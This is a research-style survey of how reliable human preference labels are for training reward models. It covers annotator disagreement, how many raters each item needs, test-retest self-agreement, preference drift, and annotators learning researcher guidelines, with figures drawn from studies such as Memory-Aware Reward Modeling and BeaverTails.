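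The project by Ziegler and colleagues, which had too little supervision, may be the best argument for supervising labelers closely. Labelers preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, even though the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the posts. The researchers suspect that some labelers checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. They had not told labelers to penalize copying, and the fast pace of data collection made the habit hard to detect. A team that accepted every label as a legitimate point of view would have no grounds to object to these labels. A higher agreement rate would not have revealed the problem either, because labelers who share a shortcut will agree with each other.

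Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement as a value in itself. They accept that carelessness, misunderstood instructions and interface problems cause real errors, and that training can reduce them, but they object to merging the remaining differences into one "correct" label. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that even methods designed for diverse preferences can still treat one of several acceptable answers as the target.

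The strongest evidence that disagreement carries information comes from the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained. They tested whether a model could identify the pairs of answers on which annotators strongly disagreed, using a measure on which random guessing scores 0.5. Standard single-score reward models did slightly worse than guessing. Models that learned a spread of scores from the individual labels reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. They were also about as good as the standard models at predicting which answer people preferred.

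If the disagreements had been random mistakes, no model could have predicted them. Close calls don't explain the result well either, because the researchers used a small gap between two scores to flag disagreement in the standard models, and this failed. But 0.65 is modest, and some content might be easier to misread, so predictable disagreement doesn't necessarily reflect firm preferences.

Ziegler and colleagues partly agree with both sides. They attributed even their own disagreements to honest trade-offs between qualities such as accuracy and completeness, but added that these trade-offs make bad labelers hard to spot. They thought averaging more labels would not remove all of these difficulties, and suggested asking labelers to describe a problem with the summary or propose a correction. Two people who disagree about a summary's worst flaw may still agree that both flaws are real.

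Much of the dispute is about what a clearer guideline does, since it can correct a misreading or impose one answer to a question of taste or values. If Jafari and colleagues had added a rule that only replies with an explicit AI disclaimer could score above 2, most of the disagreement on that item would probably have disappeared without any psychiatrist changing their mind. A developer who has decided to require disclaimers has good reason to write that rule, but the labels will then measure compliance with a policy rather than psychiatrists' preferences. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) makes a similar point about video labeling, where higher agreement can mean less arbitrary variation or the loss of meaningful differences.

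Removing bad labelers also has limits. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency was routine for the typical annotator in two preference datasets, not just for a few unreliable ones. A filter based on agreement with trusted colleagues would remove Omar along with Pia if those colleagues shared Nora's taste. Because individual labels can't be recovered from a majority vote, keeping them, with a code for who gave each one, lets a developer decide later whether to merge them.

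### How many evaluators does each item need?

Projects that collect several labels per item usually stop at three to five. Whether that is enough depends on what the labels are for.

Broukhim and colleagues had about nine people rate each of 200 replies from 1 to 100, either as text or as audio. The reliability of a single person's rating of a text reply, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.24. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k people, where r is the reliability of one:

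reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.24, the reliability of combined ratings is 0.49 for three people, 0.61 for five and 0.74 for nine, which matches the measured values. By the convention Broukhim and colleagues use, 0.5 is moderate and 0.75 is good. Reaching 0.9 would take about 29 people. Some prompts need fewer raters than others. When GPT-4o gave the two replies very different ratings, one person's choice matched the whole panel's on 76% to 78% of prompts. When its ratings were close, the match was 49% to 52%, about what chance would produce. Broukhim and colleagues therefore suggest two raters for prompts where GPT-4o's ratings differ widely and three for the rest.

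Evaluators can disagree even when their average rating is reliable. If 60% of people like long answers and 40% like short ones, surveying a thousand evaluators will measure that split precisely but won't make it smaller.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) studied how many ratings a researcher needs to show that one model is better than another. They started from datasets in which many identifiable people had rated the same items. The most complete was DICES, in which 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They repeatedly drew a random set of conversations and raters as the human reference. They then drew new raters for the same conversations to imitate a good model, and did the same but scrambled 30% of the ratings to imitate a worse one. A sound test should find that the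 unscrambled ratings match the reference better.

A test that compared the whole spread of answers could detect the difference with 1,000 ratings in total, and the best design had 100 people rate each of ten conversations. A test that kept only the most common answer for each conversation needed 5,000 ratings, with 40 people per conversation. When the researchers scrambled only 20% of the ratings, the first test needed 2,500 ratings, and the second failed even with 50,000.

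A harsh rater is harsh on every item, so their deviations don't cancel out as the number of items grows. Earlier studies didn't account for this and treated every rating as if it came from a new person. When Pandita and colleagues ignored who had given which rating in DICES, the results looked more certain than they should have, and the best number of raters for the spread test fell from 100 to 40. In a dataset of social media comments, where the same people rated batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for the majority-vote test from 500 to 2,500.

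This is a good argument against using three to five raters when the spread of opinion matters, but it isn't a general rule. For majority votes on the social media comments, the best design used one rater per comment and as many comments as possible. This result may partly reflect how few people had rated each comment, because DICES gave similar results when the researchers reduced it to five raters. All the datasets in the study contain ratings of safety, toxicity or offensiveness, so the numbers may not apply to choices between two helpful answers.

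Ranking whole systems is a different problem because it combines judgments of many items. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), an evaluation of synthetic speech in Indian languages, the ranking stabilized with 100 to 200 raters in total. Telling two similar systems apart can take far more. If people prefer one system 55% of the time, a researcher needs about 780 independent judgments for an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level, and about 4,900 if the true figure is 52%. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that most comparisons in large preference datasets have small margins and far too few judgments, so a result of "no difference" often means only that the study was too small.

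## Does the same evaluator give the same answer twice?

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time, which is about how often two different people agree. Very few other studies have measured self-agreement on the kind of comparison that developers use to train reward models. Researchers have been measuring self-agreement on translations, summaries and other texts for longer, with results ranging from poor to nearly perfect.

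### How a test-retest study works

To measure self-agreement, a researcher shows evaluators a set of items, waits, shows them the same items again and counts how many answers match. The researcher's choices at each step can change the result.

When measuring self-agreement across a whole dataset, it is best to repeat a random sample of items, because evaluators agree with themselves less often on close pairs and more often on obvious ones.

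Researchers also have to choose how long to wait before showing an evaluator the same pair again. After five minutes, evaluators may recognize the pair and repeat their answer from memory. Suppose someone remembers and repeats 30% of their answers, and would give the same answer again for 68% of the rest. Their measured self-agreement is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.68, or 78%, which is ten points higher than the 68% they would reach without memory. Hiding the earlier answers and mixing repeated items with new ones can reduce this problem, but a delay of days or weeks probably works better.

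Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, found two earlier studies that tested the effect of delay directly. In one, annotators matched words in a sentence to words in its translation, and their self-agreement fell steadily as the delay rose from one week to two weeks to a month. In the other, annotators gave ratings on a scale and became less consistent as the delay rose from a few minutes to a few days. Either fading memory or a real change in the annotators' standards would explain both results.

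When researchers show an evaluator the same pair of outputs twice, they have to decide whether to swap the order the second time. An evaluator who always picks the left-hand reply without reading will agree with themselves every time if the order stays the same, and never if it is reversed. Keeping the order therefore hides a habit of favoring one side, while reversing it makes that habit hard to distinguish from ordinary inconsistency. Researchers can separate the two by repeating half the pairs in the original order and half in reverse.

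Finally, the researcher counts matches. On a five-point preference scale, they might treat a change from "A much better" to "A slightly better", or from "A slightly better" to a tie, as either a match or a mismatch.

Measured self-agreement can also be too low. Amidei cites Krippendorff's warning that retesting can make people careless, distracted or less strict as they tire. The evaluator's situation may also have changed. One participant in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked for help scheduling work on a presentation due the next day. Someone judging replies to that question again three days later would already have given the presentation and might care about different things.

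Annotators who return for a second round may also differ from those who don't. Abercrombie and colleagues ran their own retest after two weeks, and only 16 of the 30 people who started finished both rounds. If the more conscientious people were more likely to return, the results overstate how consistent a typical annotator is.

### Why so few measurements exist

Abercrombie and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, which lists more than 80,000 papers. Only 56 relevant papers reported self-agreement, and over half of them were about machine translation. Fifteen didn't give enough detail to work out how much time passed between an evaluator's first and second judgments of an item. Most of the others repeated items within a single session, where memory should have the largest effect.

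Preference data for language models has the same gap. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) criticized early RLHF work, including OpenAI's summarization projects, because nobody had evaluated the reliability of the preferences behind it. This is slightly overstated, because both of OpenAI's teams had at least measured agreement between people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* studied self-agreement in PRISM, a large dataset of chatbot ratings, but had to rely on near-duplicate items that the same person happened to have rated.

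Repeating items costs money that could have bought labels on new pairs. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that this can be worthwhile for monitoring annotators and paying them according to their effort. In its calculations, checking annotators against their own earlier answers is more informative than checking them against an expert's, over a wide range of sample sizes. The advantage is largest when opinion on a pair is split close to 50–50, where an honest annotator would often disagree with the expert anyway.

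This argument assumes that annotators who are trying rarely contradict themselves. If honest annotators reverse a third of their choices after three days, a developer who pays for consistency may penalize people who were assigned close pairs and reward people who use the same shortcut every time.

*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) describes software that combines an annotator's self-agreement and agreement with others into one reliability score, with an adjustable weight on each. The weights matter a great deal for an annotator with firm but unusual tastes, who will score high on self-agreement but low on agreement with others.

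### Repeated judgments of model outputs

Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so unlike most evaluators, they didn't have to guess what a stranger had meant. One reply in each pair drew on personal details about the participant, and the other didn't. The researchers had picked the pairs in which those details made the most difference. Participants could rate either reply as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same.

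| First answer | Same reply preferred after three days | Rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| Both together | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

The intervals treat the 75 comparisons as independent, but only ten people made them. If some people are more consistent than others, each additional answer from the same person adds less information. A modest correlation of 0.1 between one person's results would widen the overall interval to about 53–80%.

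In all 75 pairs, the participant had originally preferred one reply, so an answer of "about the same" the second time counted as a mismatch. The 24 mismatches may therefore include some people who became indifferent as well as some who changed sides. In the full dataset, 18% of judgments were ties. If second answers had the same tie rate but were unrelated to the first, participants would have chosen the same side about 41% of the time. The observed 68% is a little under halfway from that baseline to perfect consistency.

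The participants may still have had clear preferences. Ignoring ties, a person who picks their favored reply 80% of the time on every pair will match their own earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an 80% chance of picking the favored reply corresponds to a score difference of about 1.4. The rates for strong and slight preferences correspond to differences of about 1.7 and 0.9, as one would expect if people say "much better" when the gap between two replies feels larger.

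Stronger preferences are plausibly more repeatable, but these numbers don't establish it. Even if strength made no difference, about one in six studies of this size would show a gap of 15 points or more by chance. The gap may also reflect differences between people, if a few decisive and consistent people gave most of the "much better" answers. Still, the researchers were worried enough about the slight preferences to exclude them when training and testing their reward model, which left 291 of the 673 pairs on which people had expressed any preference. Even among the strong preferences, about one in four weren't repeated three days later.

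*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like much better consistency. Eight annotators rated the similarity of the two chatbot replies in each pair on a scale from 1 to 5. In one round they rated overall similarity, and a day later they rated similarity of meaning and of form separately. In each round, every annotator saw three pairs a second time with the order reversed. The two ratings matched exactly in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and they never differed by more than one point.

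Some of this contrast comes from how the two studies counted changed answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* counted even a one-point change, such as from "A slightly better" to "about the same", as a failure. The exact-match rate for overall similarity was 67%, almost the same as the 68% for preferences, although a five-point scale gives people more ways to miss an exact match.

The tasks also differed in ways that should have made it easier for Qiu and colleagues' annotators to give the same rating twice. They rated how similar two replies were, which doesn't depend on the order of the replies, so a habit of favoring the left-hand side can't change the rating. At least 12 other items separated each repeat from its original, which Qiu and colleagues consider a substantial delay. But the two rounds together had over 80 items and took only about an hour, so the shortest gaps were probably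 around ten minutes, and some annotators may well have remembered their ratings. With only 24 repeats, the interval around 67% runs from about 47% to 82%, and it doesn't account for each person contributing three repeats.

### Translations and summaries

Machine translation researchers measured self-agreement on pairwise comparisons before RLHF became common. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) had students fluent in German and English judge machine translations of TED talks. Fourteen students chose the better of two translations or indicated no preference, and sixteen rated single translations from 1 to 5. A quarter of the items appeared twice, in different sections of the task.

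Average self-agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.51 for the comparisons and 0.40 for the ratings. This difference was not statistically significant, though the students also found comparisons slightly easier. Neither figure is high, even though Kreutzer and colleagues chose pairs of translations that differed as much as possible on an automatic measure of quality. Agreement between students was much lower, at 0.24 for comparisons and 0.23 for ratings.

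Kreutzer and colleagues then removed the least consistent students to see whether the rest would agree more with each other. For ratings, they first adjusted for some people using higher numbers than others. Keeping only the eight most consistent students raised agreement on ratings from 0.28 to 0.51. For comparisons, keeping the five most consistent raised it from 0.24 to 0.39.

Inconsistency therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the original disagreement. The five students who remained in the comparison task had an average self-agreement of 0.73, nearly twice their agreement with each other. Their standards seem to have been fairly steady but different from one student to the next. Part of their high self-agreement must be luck, though, because Kreutzer and colleagues selected them for their self-agreement on the same repeated pairs.

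Summarization provides a more natural test. In the Text Analysis Conference, a regular competition for automatic summarizers, teams could enter two versions of a system, and these sometimes produced identical summaries. One assessor scored all the summaries on a topic in random order, so some assessors scored the same text twice, usually with many other summaries in between. *Assessing the Effect of Inconsistent Assessors on Summarization Evaluation* (Owczarzak, Rankel and colleagues, 2012) found 230 to 430 identical pairs a year, and about 60 for each assessor in 2011.

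In their 2011 results, some assessors were much more consistent than others. Alpha ranged from 0.49 to 0.93 for how well a summary responded to the topic, and from 0.52 to 0.87 for readability. These assessors had detailed guidelines, and alpha gave them partial credit for near misses, so the higher scores don't show that people judge summaries more consistently than chatbot replies. Leaving out the topics judged by the one or two least consistent assessors barely changed the competition's ranking of systems, because each system's score was an average over many topics.

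### Which part of a judgment repeats?

Owczarzak and colleagues found the highest self-agreement, 0.87 to 0.98, with the Pyramid method, in which an assessor marks the pieces of important information in a summary and adds up their weights. An assessor can mark different pieces the second time and still reach a similar total, so high agreement on the final score can hide inconsistency in which pieces are marked. One assessor was among the most consistent at scoring readability but poor at picking out the same information across different summaries of a topic.

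The early steps of a judgment can also be more stable than its conclusion. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) studied one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment with one of seven plot functions, such as "exchange", "disruption" or "return". The expert, who had invented the labels, did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months.

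| Myth | Self-agreement on boundaries (kappa) | Self-agreement on labels (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Inanna and Enki | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Inanna's Descent | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Gudea Cylinders | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The expert mostly divided the text in the same places but labelled the segments differently. The label changes had a pattern in two of the myths, where the expert often went through much the same sequence of functions but started each one a segment earlier or later than before. The label kappas therefore understate the stability of the interpretation, because they count a function shifted by one segment as a mismatch on every line of that segment. Shvets noticed this pattern in the results and only then designed the test for it, so it needs confirmation on new data.

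Shvets also gave the task to three families of language models, which didn't show the same large gap between boundaries and labels in every myth. Shvets proposes using the gap to detect "human" annotations that came from a model, but one human reader is far too few for that. The models also repeated the task almost immediately, while the expert waited months. Shvets argues that the delay can't explain the expert's gap because the delay was the same for boundaries and labels. But memory for labels might fade faster than memory for boundaries, and the same expert might have reproduced both after a day.

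An evaluator who compares the same two chatbot replies twice may reverse their choice for different reasons. They might notice both times that one reply contains an error and the other rambles, but change their mind about which fault is worse. Or they might miss the error the second time. A retest needs to collect reasons as well as choices to tell these cases apart.

### Are people more consistent with themselves than with each other?

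Comparing self-agreement with inter-annotator agreement can show how much of the disagreement between people comes from lasting differences between them. Take one pair of outputs, and let p be an evaluator's chance of picking A. This chance may differ from person to person. If it stays fixed for each person and nobody remembers their first answer, then on average:

self-agreement − inter-annotator agreement = 2 × (variance of p across evaluators)

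When 88% of the labels on a pair favor A, the variance in evaluators' chances of picking A is zero if they all have the same 88% chance. If each evaluator always repeats their own answer, the variance is about 0.106 (0.88 × 0.12), and evaluators agree with themselves 21 percentage points more often than with each other.

If evaluators agreed with themselves only about as often as they agreed with each other, they would be nearly interchangeable. Two people would disagree mainly because each is inconsistent, rather than because their tastes differ, and one person judging twice would produce similar disagreements. A developer could learn about as much by asking one person repeatedly as by asking many people, and would gain little from recording who gave which label.

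The table below lists the studies that measured both annotators' agreement with themselves and their agreement with each other. In two of them, people labeled text. Abercrombie and colleagues asked their 16 returning annotators whether texts were offensive, what sentiment they expressed, whether one sentence followed from another and whether a phrase referred to anything. In Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024), *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*, one annotator sorted 339 news stories by topic twice, without seeing the first labels the second time, and another person sorted the same stories. The last column gives one person's disagreement with themselves divided by the disagreement between people. For alpha, this assumes that the disagreement expected by chance is the same in both cases, which is only roughly true.

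| Study | Task | Measure | Same person | Different people | Self-disagreement as a share of disagreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Better of two translations | Alpha | 0.51 | 0.24 | 65% |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Rating a translation from 1 to 5 | Alpha | 0.40 | 0.23 | 78% |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Four text-labeling tasks | Raw agreement | 74.2% | 66.7% | 77% |
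| Kuzman and Ljubešić | Topic of a news story | Alpha | 0.80 | 0.73 | 75% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Overall similarity of two replies | Within one point | 100% | 78% | 0% |

In the first four rows, people disagreed with themselves about two-thirds to four-fifths as much as with each other. The 0% in the last row is very uncertain because it comes from only 24 repeats. If annotators changed their answers by more than one point 14% of the time, 24 repeats could still plausibly include no such change. At that rate, they would disagree with themselves over 60% as much as with each other.

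These figures suggest that inconsistency within each person could account for much of the disagreement between people. They could understate that inconsistency, since remembering their earlier answers makes people look more consistent than they are. Real changes in people's standards between sittings would make the figures overstate it.

None of these studies asked annotators which of two chatbot replies was better. Kuzman and Ljubešić retested only one person. Abercrombie and colleagues used only texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed a lot, which probably lowered annotators' agreement with themselves and with each other. Their 16 annotators were all about equally consistent, with self-agreement between 67.5% and 81.5%, whereas consistency varied much more among Kreutzer and colleagues' students and Owczarzak and colleagues' assessors.

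Abercrombie and colleagues also tried to use the two measures to explain disagreement on individual texts. They expected low agreement between people with high self-agreement to indicate a subjective text, and low scores on both to indicate an ambiguous or difficult one. Two researchers then labeled the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their labels had no significant relationship with the agreement scores. Agreement between the two researchers was itself low, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 on the four tasks, so the result is only weak evidence against the idea.

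*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* can't settle the question for chatbot replies, because only one person judged each pair. Its 68% self-agreement is lower than the 73% agreement between OpenAI's labelers on summaries because of differences such as the difficulty of the pairs, the delay between judgments and the treatment of ties. The gap doesn't show that people agree with each other more than with themselves, which the formula rules out, on average, when the pairs are the same and preferences are fixed.

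A proper comparison of self-agreement and inter-annotator agreement needs many repeat judgments of the same pairs, some by the same person and some by different people. If self-agreement were 78% and inter-annotator agreement were 73%, a researcher would need nearly 1,200 repeats of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each person contributed many answers.

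## Do preferences drift over weeks or over a labeling project?

A single retest shows how often people change their answers, but not whether their preferences are drifting in one direction, because someone who reverses a choice this week may reverse it again the next. To detect drift, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions many times. Two studies of moral choices did this over one to two weeks and found a lot of variation but only weak signs of drift. Labels in real projects can drift much further, often because the task, the outputs or the workforce has changed.

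### Who should get the kidney?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, the patients differed in features such as how long they had waited, how many elderly dependents they had and how many years of life they would gain. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the features and sometimes swapped the patients' positions to make repeated pairs harder to recognize.

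Response stability is the share of a repeated pair's presentations on which a person gave their own most frequent answer. It was at least 99% on three pairs designed to be easy and 86–88% on three designed to divide opinion, so people departed from their usual answer on the controversial pairs 12–14% of the time. In the smaller experiment, the rate was 10% on the one pair that really divided people. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18%, but its tables don't go as high as 18%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger experiment gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

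The result on easy pairs suggests that carelessness was rare. If evaluators answered at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, they would get about 5% of obvious pairs wrong. These participants departed from their usual answer no more than 1% of the time. But they were a select group, because all had strong records on the recruitment platform and the researchers discarded any session in which someone failed an attention check.

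In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with more people, eight features per patient and up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Six pairs again appeared twice in each session. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and were more consistent when nearly all the features favored the same patient.

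Both studies lost many participants. Keswani and colleagues recruited 1,410 people and analyzed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions; only 132 completed all five. Boerstler and colleagues kept 52 of 82 participants in their larger experiment. The results may therefore overstate how stable typical participants' preferences are, as may those of Abercrombie and colleagues' retest.

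### Converting stability to self-agreement

Response stability looks higher than self-agreement because it compares each answer with the person's usual answer, while self-agreement compares two answers that may both vary. If someone gives their usual answer with probability s, independently each time, their self-agreement will be s² + (1 − s)², as in the earlier calculation for the Bradley-Terry model.

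| Departures from the usual answer | Expected self-agreement |
|---|---|
| 6% | 89% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 14% | 76% |
| 20% | 68% |

The 20% at the unstable end of Keswani and colleagues' range therefore corresponds to 68%, the same figure as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, whose participants compared chatbot replies three days apart. The results looked very different only because the researchers used different measures.

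The conversion is approximate, partly because response stability comes out too high when there are few repeats. Whichever answer is more common counts as the usual one, even if it is more common only by chance. Keswani and colleagues' participants saw each repeated pair six to ten times. Someone who flips a coin for every answer has a true stability of 50%, but will average 66% over six presentations and 62% over ten. The bias is much smaller for people with clear preferences. Someone with a true stability of 80% will average about 81% over six.

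Averaging over people creates an error in the other direction. If half the participants always give their usual answer and the other half give it 60% of the time, the average is 80%. The first half agree with themselves 100% of the time and the second half 52%, for an average of 76%. If everyone gave their usual answer 80% of the time, they would agree with themselves only 68% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues published the spread between individuals, which allows a better estimate. On their three controversial pairs, people would agree with themselves about 80% of the time, while two different people would agree only 50–60% of the time. People therefore disagreed with themselves less than half as much as they disagreed with each other, compared with two-thirds to four-fifths as much in most of the studies of translations and text labels. Part of this difference arises because Boerstler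 and colleagues picked the three pairs to divide people. Still, most of the disagreement about these patients reflected lasting differences of opinion.

### Close calls and slow answers

Haste doesn't explain most of the instability. On all three controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues' participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice, with a median of eight seconds against six otherwise. Misclicks don't seem to explain it either. After each choice, participants were asked to confirm which patient would get the kidney, and they went back less than 2% of the time.

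The number of features that differ also seems to matter less than how evenly they balance. In one of the easy pairs, the patients differed on all five features, as they did in the controversial pairs, yet stability was 99%. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to all the pairs they saw to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature, then used those weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. Answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer. On controversial pairs, the rank correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match.

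Keswani and colleagues found the same pattern and linked instability to slower answers and the use of more features. They argue that instability is therefore more than random noise. But under the Bradley-Terry model, noise alone makes reversals more common on close pairs, even if a person's weights never change.

Their measure of difficulty may also exaggerate the link. Someone who answers more randomly gets smaller estimated weights, which makes the options in every pair look closer in value. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size and still found the link.

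### Is it noise or a shift?

Response stability doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so it can't be used to distinguish noise from a shift in preference. Someone who picks patient A five times and then patient B five times has a stability of 50%, and so does someone who alternates between them. The first person probably changed their mind, while the second may have no preference.

Keswani and colleagues therefore added a second measure, model stability, which uses all of a person's answers, not just those to repeated pairs. For each session, they fit a simple statistical model to the person's 60 answers to predict which patient the person would choose. They then calculated how often the models from two sessions predicted the same choice on 10,000 random pairs, with a correction for chance similar to Cohen's kappa.

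Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less, which is consistent with preference drift. The correlation between model stability and the time gap was −0.12, so the length of the gap accounts for about 1% of the variation. The sessions furthest apart nearly always include the first one, so the trend might come from people getting used to the task during the first session or two, with little drift afterward.

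Models fitted to a person's answers from different sessions can disagree even when the person's preferences haven't changed. To test this, Boerstler and colleagues invented a rule that gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer, breaks ties by the number of dependents, and so on, then applied it without exception to the questions participants had seen. Models fitted to different sessions of these artificial answers agreed only 88.6% of the time, because 60 answers aren't enough to recover the rule exactly. Models fitted to real people's sessions agreed 79.6% of the time, which the researchers took as evidence that people change how they decide.

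Noise could also produce that gap. Real people depart from their usual answer on hard pairs, which alone would make their session models differ, and the artificial answers contain no such randomness. A fairer baseline would apply the same rule with a realistic amount of random variation.

Prediction errors over time are better evidence of a lasting change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to answers from one session and tested it on later ones. If the noise in people's answers were constant, the model would be wrong as often after a week as after a day. Among the 153 people who were relatively unstable on both measures, errors rose as people answered more questions for models trained on three of the four possible sessions. The increase was only a few percentage points, and it could also mean that people answered more carelessly toward the end.

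The repeated pairs allow a more direct test, because they appear both within and between sessions. Suppose a person picks patient A with probability p₁ in one session and p₂ in another. Then, on average:

self-agreement within sessions − self-agreement between sessions = (p₁ − p₂)²

If nobody's preferences change, the two rates will be equal, no matter how noisy the answers are. A shift from picking A 90% of the time to 70% creates a gap of only four points, while a shift from 90% to 10% creates a gap of 64, so the test would miss small shifts but easily detect reversals. Memory could inflate agreement within a session, so it would be safer to compare sessions two days apart with those eight days apart. Both studies pool all the repeats into one stability figure, but Keswani and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could run this test.

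### Do people simplify their rules?

Some people did seem to change how they decided. Keswani and colleagues split their participants into four groups at the median on each measure of stability.

| Group | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable models | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable answers, unstable models | 49 | Did the same, after starting with more features |
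| Unstable answers, stable models | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable answers, unstable models | 153 | Kept using many features, but their weights changed from session to session |

The 196 people with relatively stable answers may have simplified how they decided because they got tired, since looking only at a patient's life expectancy is much less work than weighing eight features. Or they may have started with no settled view and worked one out through practice. If they got tired, a developer should give more weight to their early answers, which took everything into account. If they were working out a view, their later answers are the better guide. Researchers can't tell which happened from the choices alone, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that they should also collect people's reasons.

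Participants who completed all five sessions also reported how much each feature had influenced them. The two groups with stable answers credited more features than their choices seemed to reflect. This fits the idea that they still cared about the other features but had stopped checking them, though people may also be bad at describing how they decide. The difference between groups was borderline, and two other comparisons of self-reports with choices found no difference between groups.

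The evidence that the 153 people in the bottom row moved in any particular direction is weaker. Keswani and colleagues report that these people's weights shifted more over time, with a correlation of 0.74 between the amount of shift and the session number. But the measure adds up all the changes between consecutive sessions, so it can never fall. Even someone whose weights changed at random and ended where they began would show a steady rise. These people also answered faster than the 55 in the row above, so carelessness may explain some of their instability, even if it doesn't explain most of the instability across all participants.

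These studies asked members of the public about hypothetical patients and gave all the relevant facts in a short table. Evaluators who compare chatbot replies have to find the important differences themselves, which gives them more opportunities to change their answers. A week or two is also shorter than many labeling projects.

### When the yardstick moves

The outputs in a labeling project change as developers improve the model, and evaluators may judge new outputs against recent ones. In an early version of their project, Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to rate each output from 1 to 10. The ratings drifted during training because labelers adjusted to the model's changing outputs. A summary rated 7 when most were terrible might be rated 5 once most were decent, even if the labeler's idea of a good summary had stayed the same. Ziegler and colleagues don't report the size of the drift,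 but it was one of their reasons for switching to comparisons.

Comparisons should help because the evaluator applies the same standard to both outputs, but they may not remove the problem entirely. When Bai and colleagues compared a set of models, the scores they calculated from crowdworkers' choices were closer together than in an earlier experiment. They mainly attribute this to a change in how the models generated text, but they also suggest that the crowdworkers' expectations may have changed because they had mostly been talking to better models. Someone used to good replies might find two mediocre ones equally poor and choose between them more randomly.

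Expectations can also shift over a few texts. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators scored texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). One annotator said that after several subjective texts in a row, they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and scored the next texts lower as a result.

This project also shows how easily researchers can mistake a selection effect for drift. Two annotators rescored 250 of the 1,000 texts after four months, but 220 of those texts were chosen because one annotator's original score had been more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Many of those scores were probably flukes, which would weaken the correlation between old and new scores even if the annotators' standards hadn't changed. The two annotators' new scores had correlations of only 0.58 and 0.42 with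 their own old ones, but 0.68 with each other's. This could be misread as a shift to a common standard, but their original scores on the full set of texts already had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, so the second round mostly returned them to their usual level of agreement. Rescoring a random sample would have been a fairer test of drift.

### Learning what the researchers want

The largest change in agreement comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of safety judgments from Peking University. The researchers hired about 70 full-time annotators through a labeling company, checked at least a tenth of the labels in each batch, and rejected every batch for the first two weeks. Over two months, the annotators' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

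Ji and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to a change in the task. At first, annotators had to decide whether a reply was safe and rank the competing replies in a single step. They often disagreed with the research team about whether a factual error makes a reply harmful, or how an assistant should discuss topics such as gun control. The researchers then had annotators check each reply against 14 categories of harm before ranking the replies, which raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. For part of the project, the labeling company also brought the annotators' questions to the research team almost daily.

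The annotators got better at applying the researchers' rules, but their own preferences may not have changed. The rates at which they agreed with each other support this. If two people each match the researchers on a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will match each other 82% of the time. In the larger version of the dataset, annotators agreed 81.7% of the time on whether a reply was safe, but only 62% on which reply was more helpful and 61% on which was more harmless. The improvement therefore probably came mainly from the safety labels, where annotators had a checklist to follow. On the comparisons, they still agreed with each other about as often as Anthropic's crowdworkers had agreed with its researchers.

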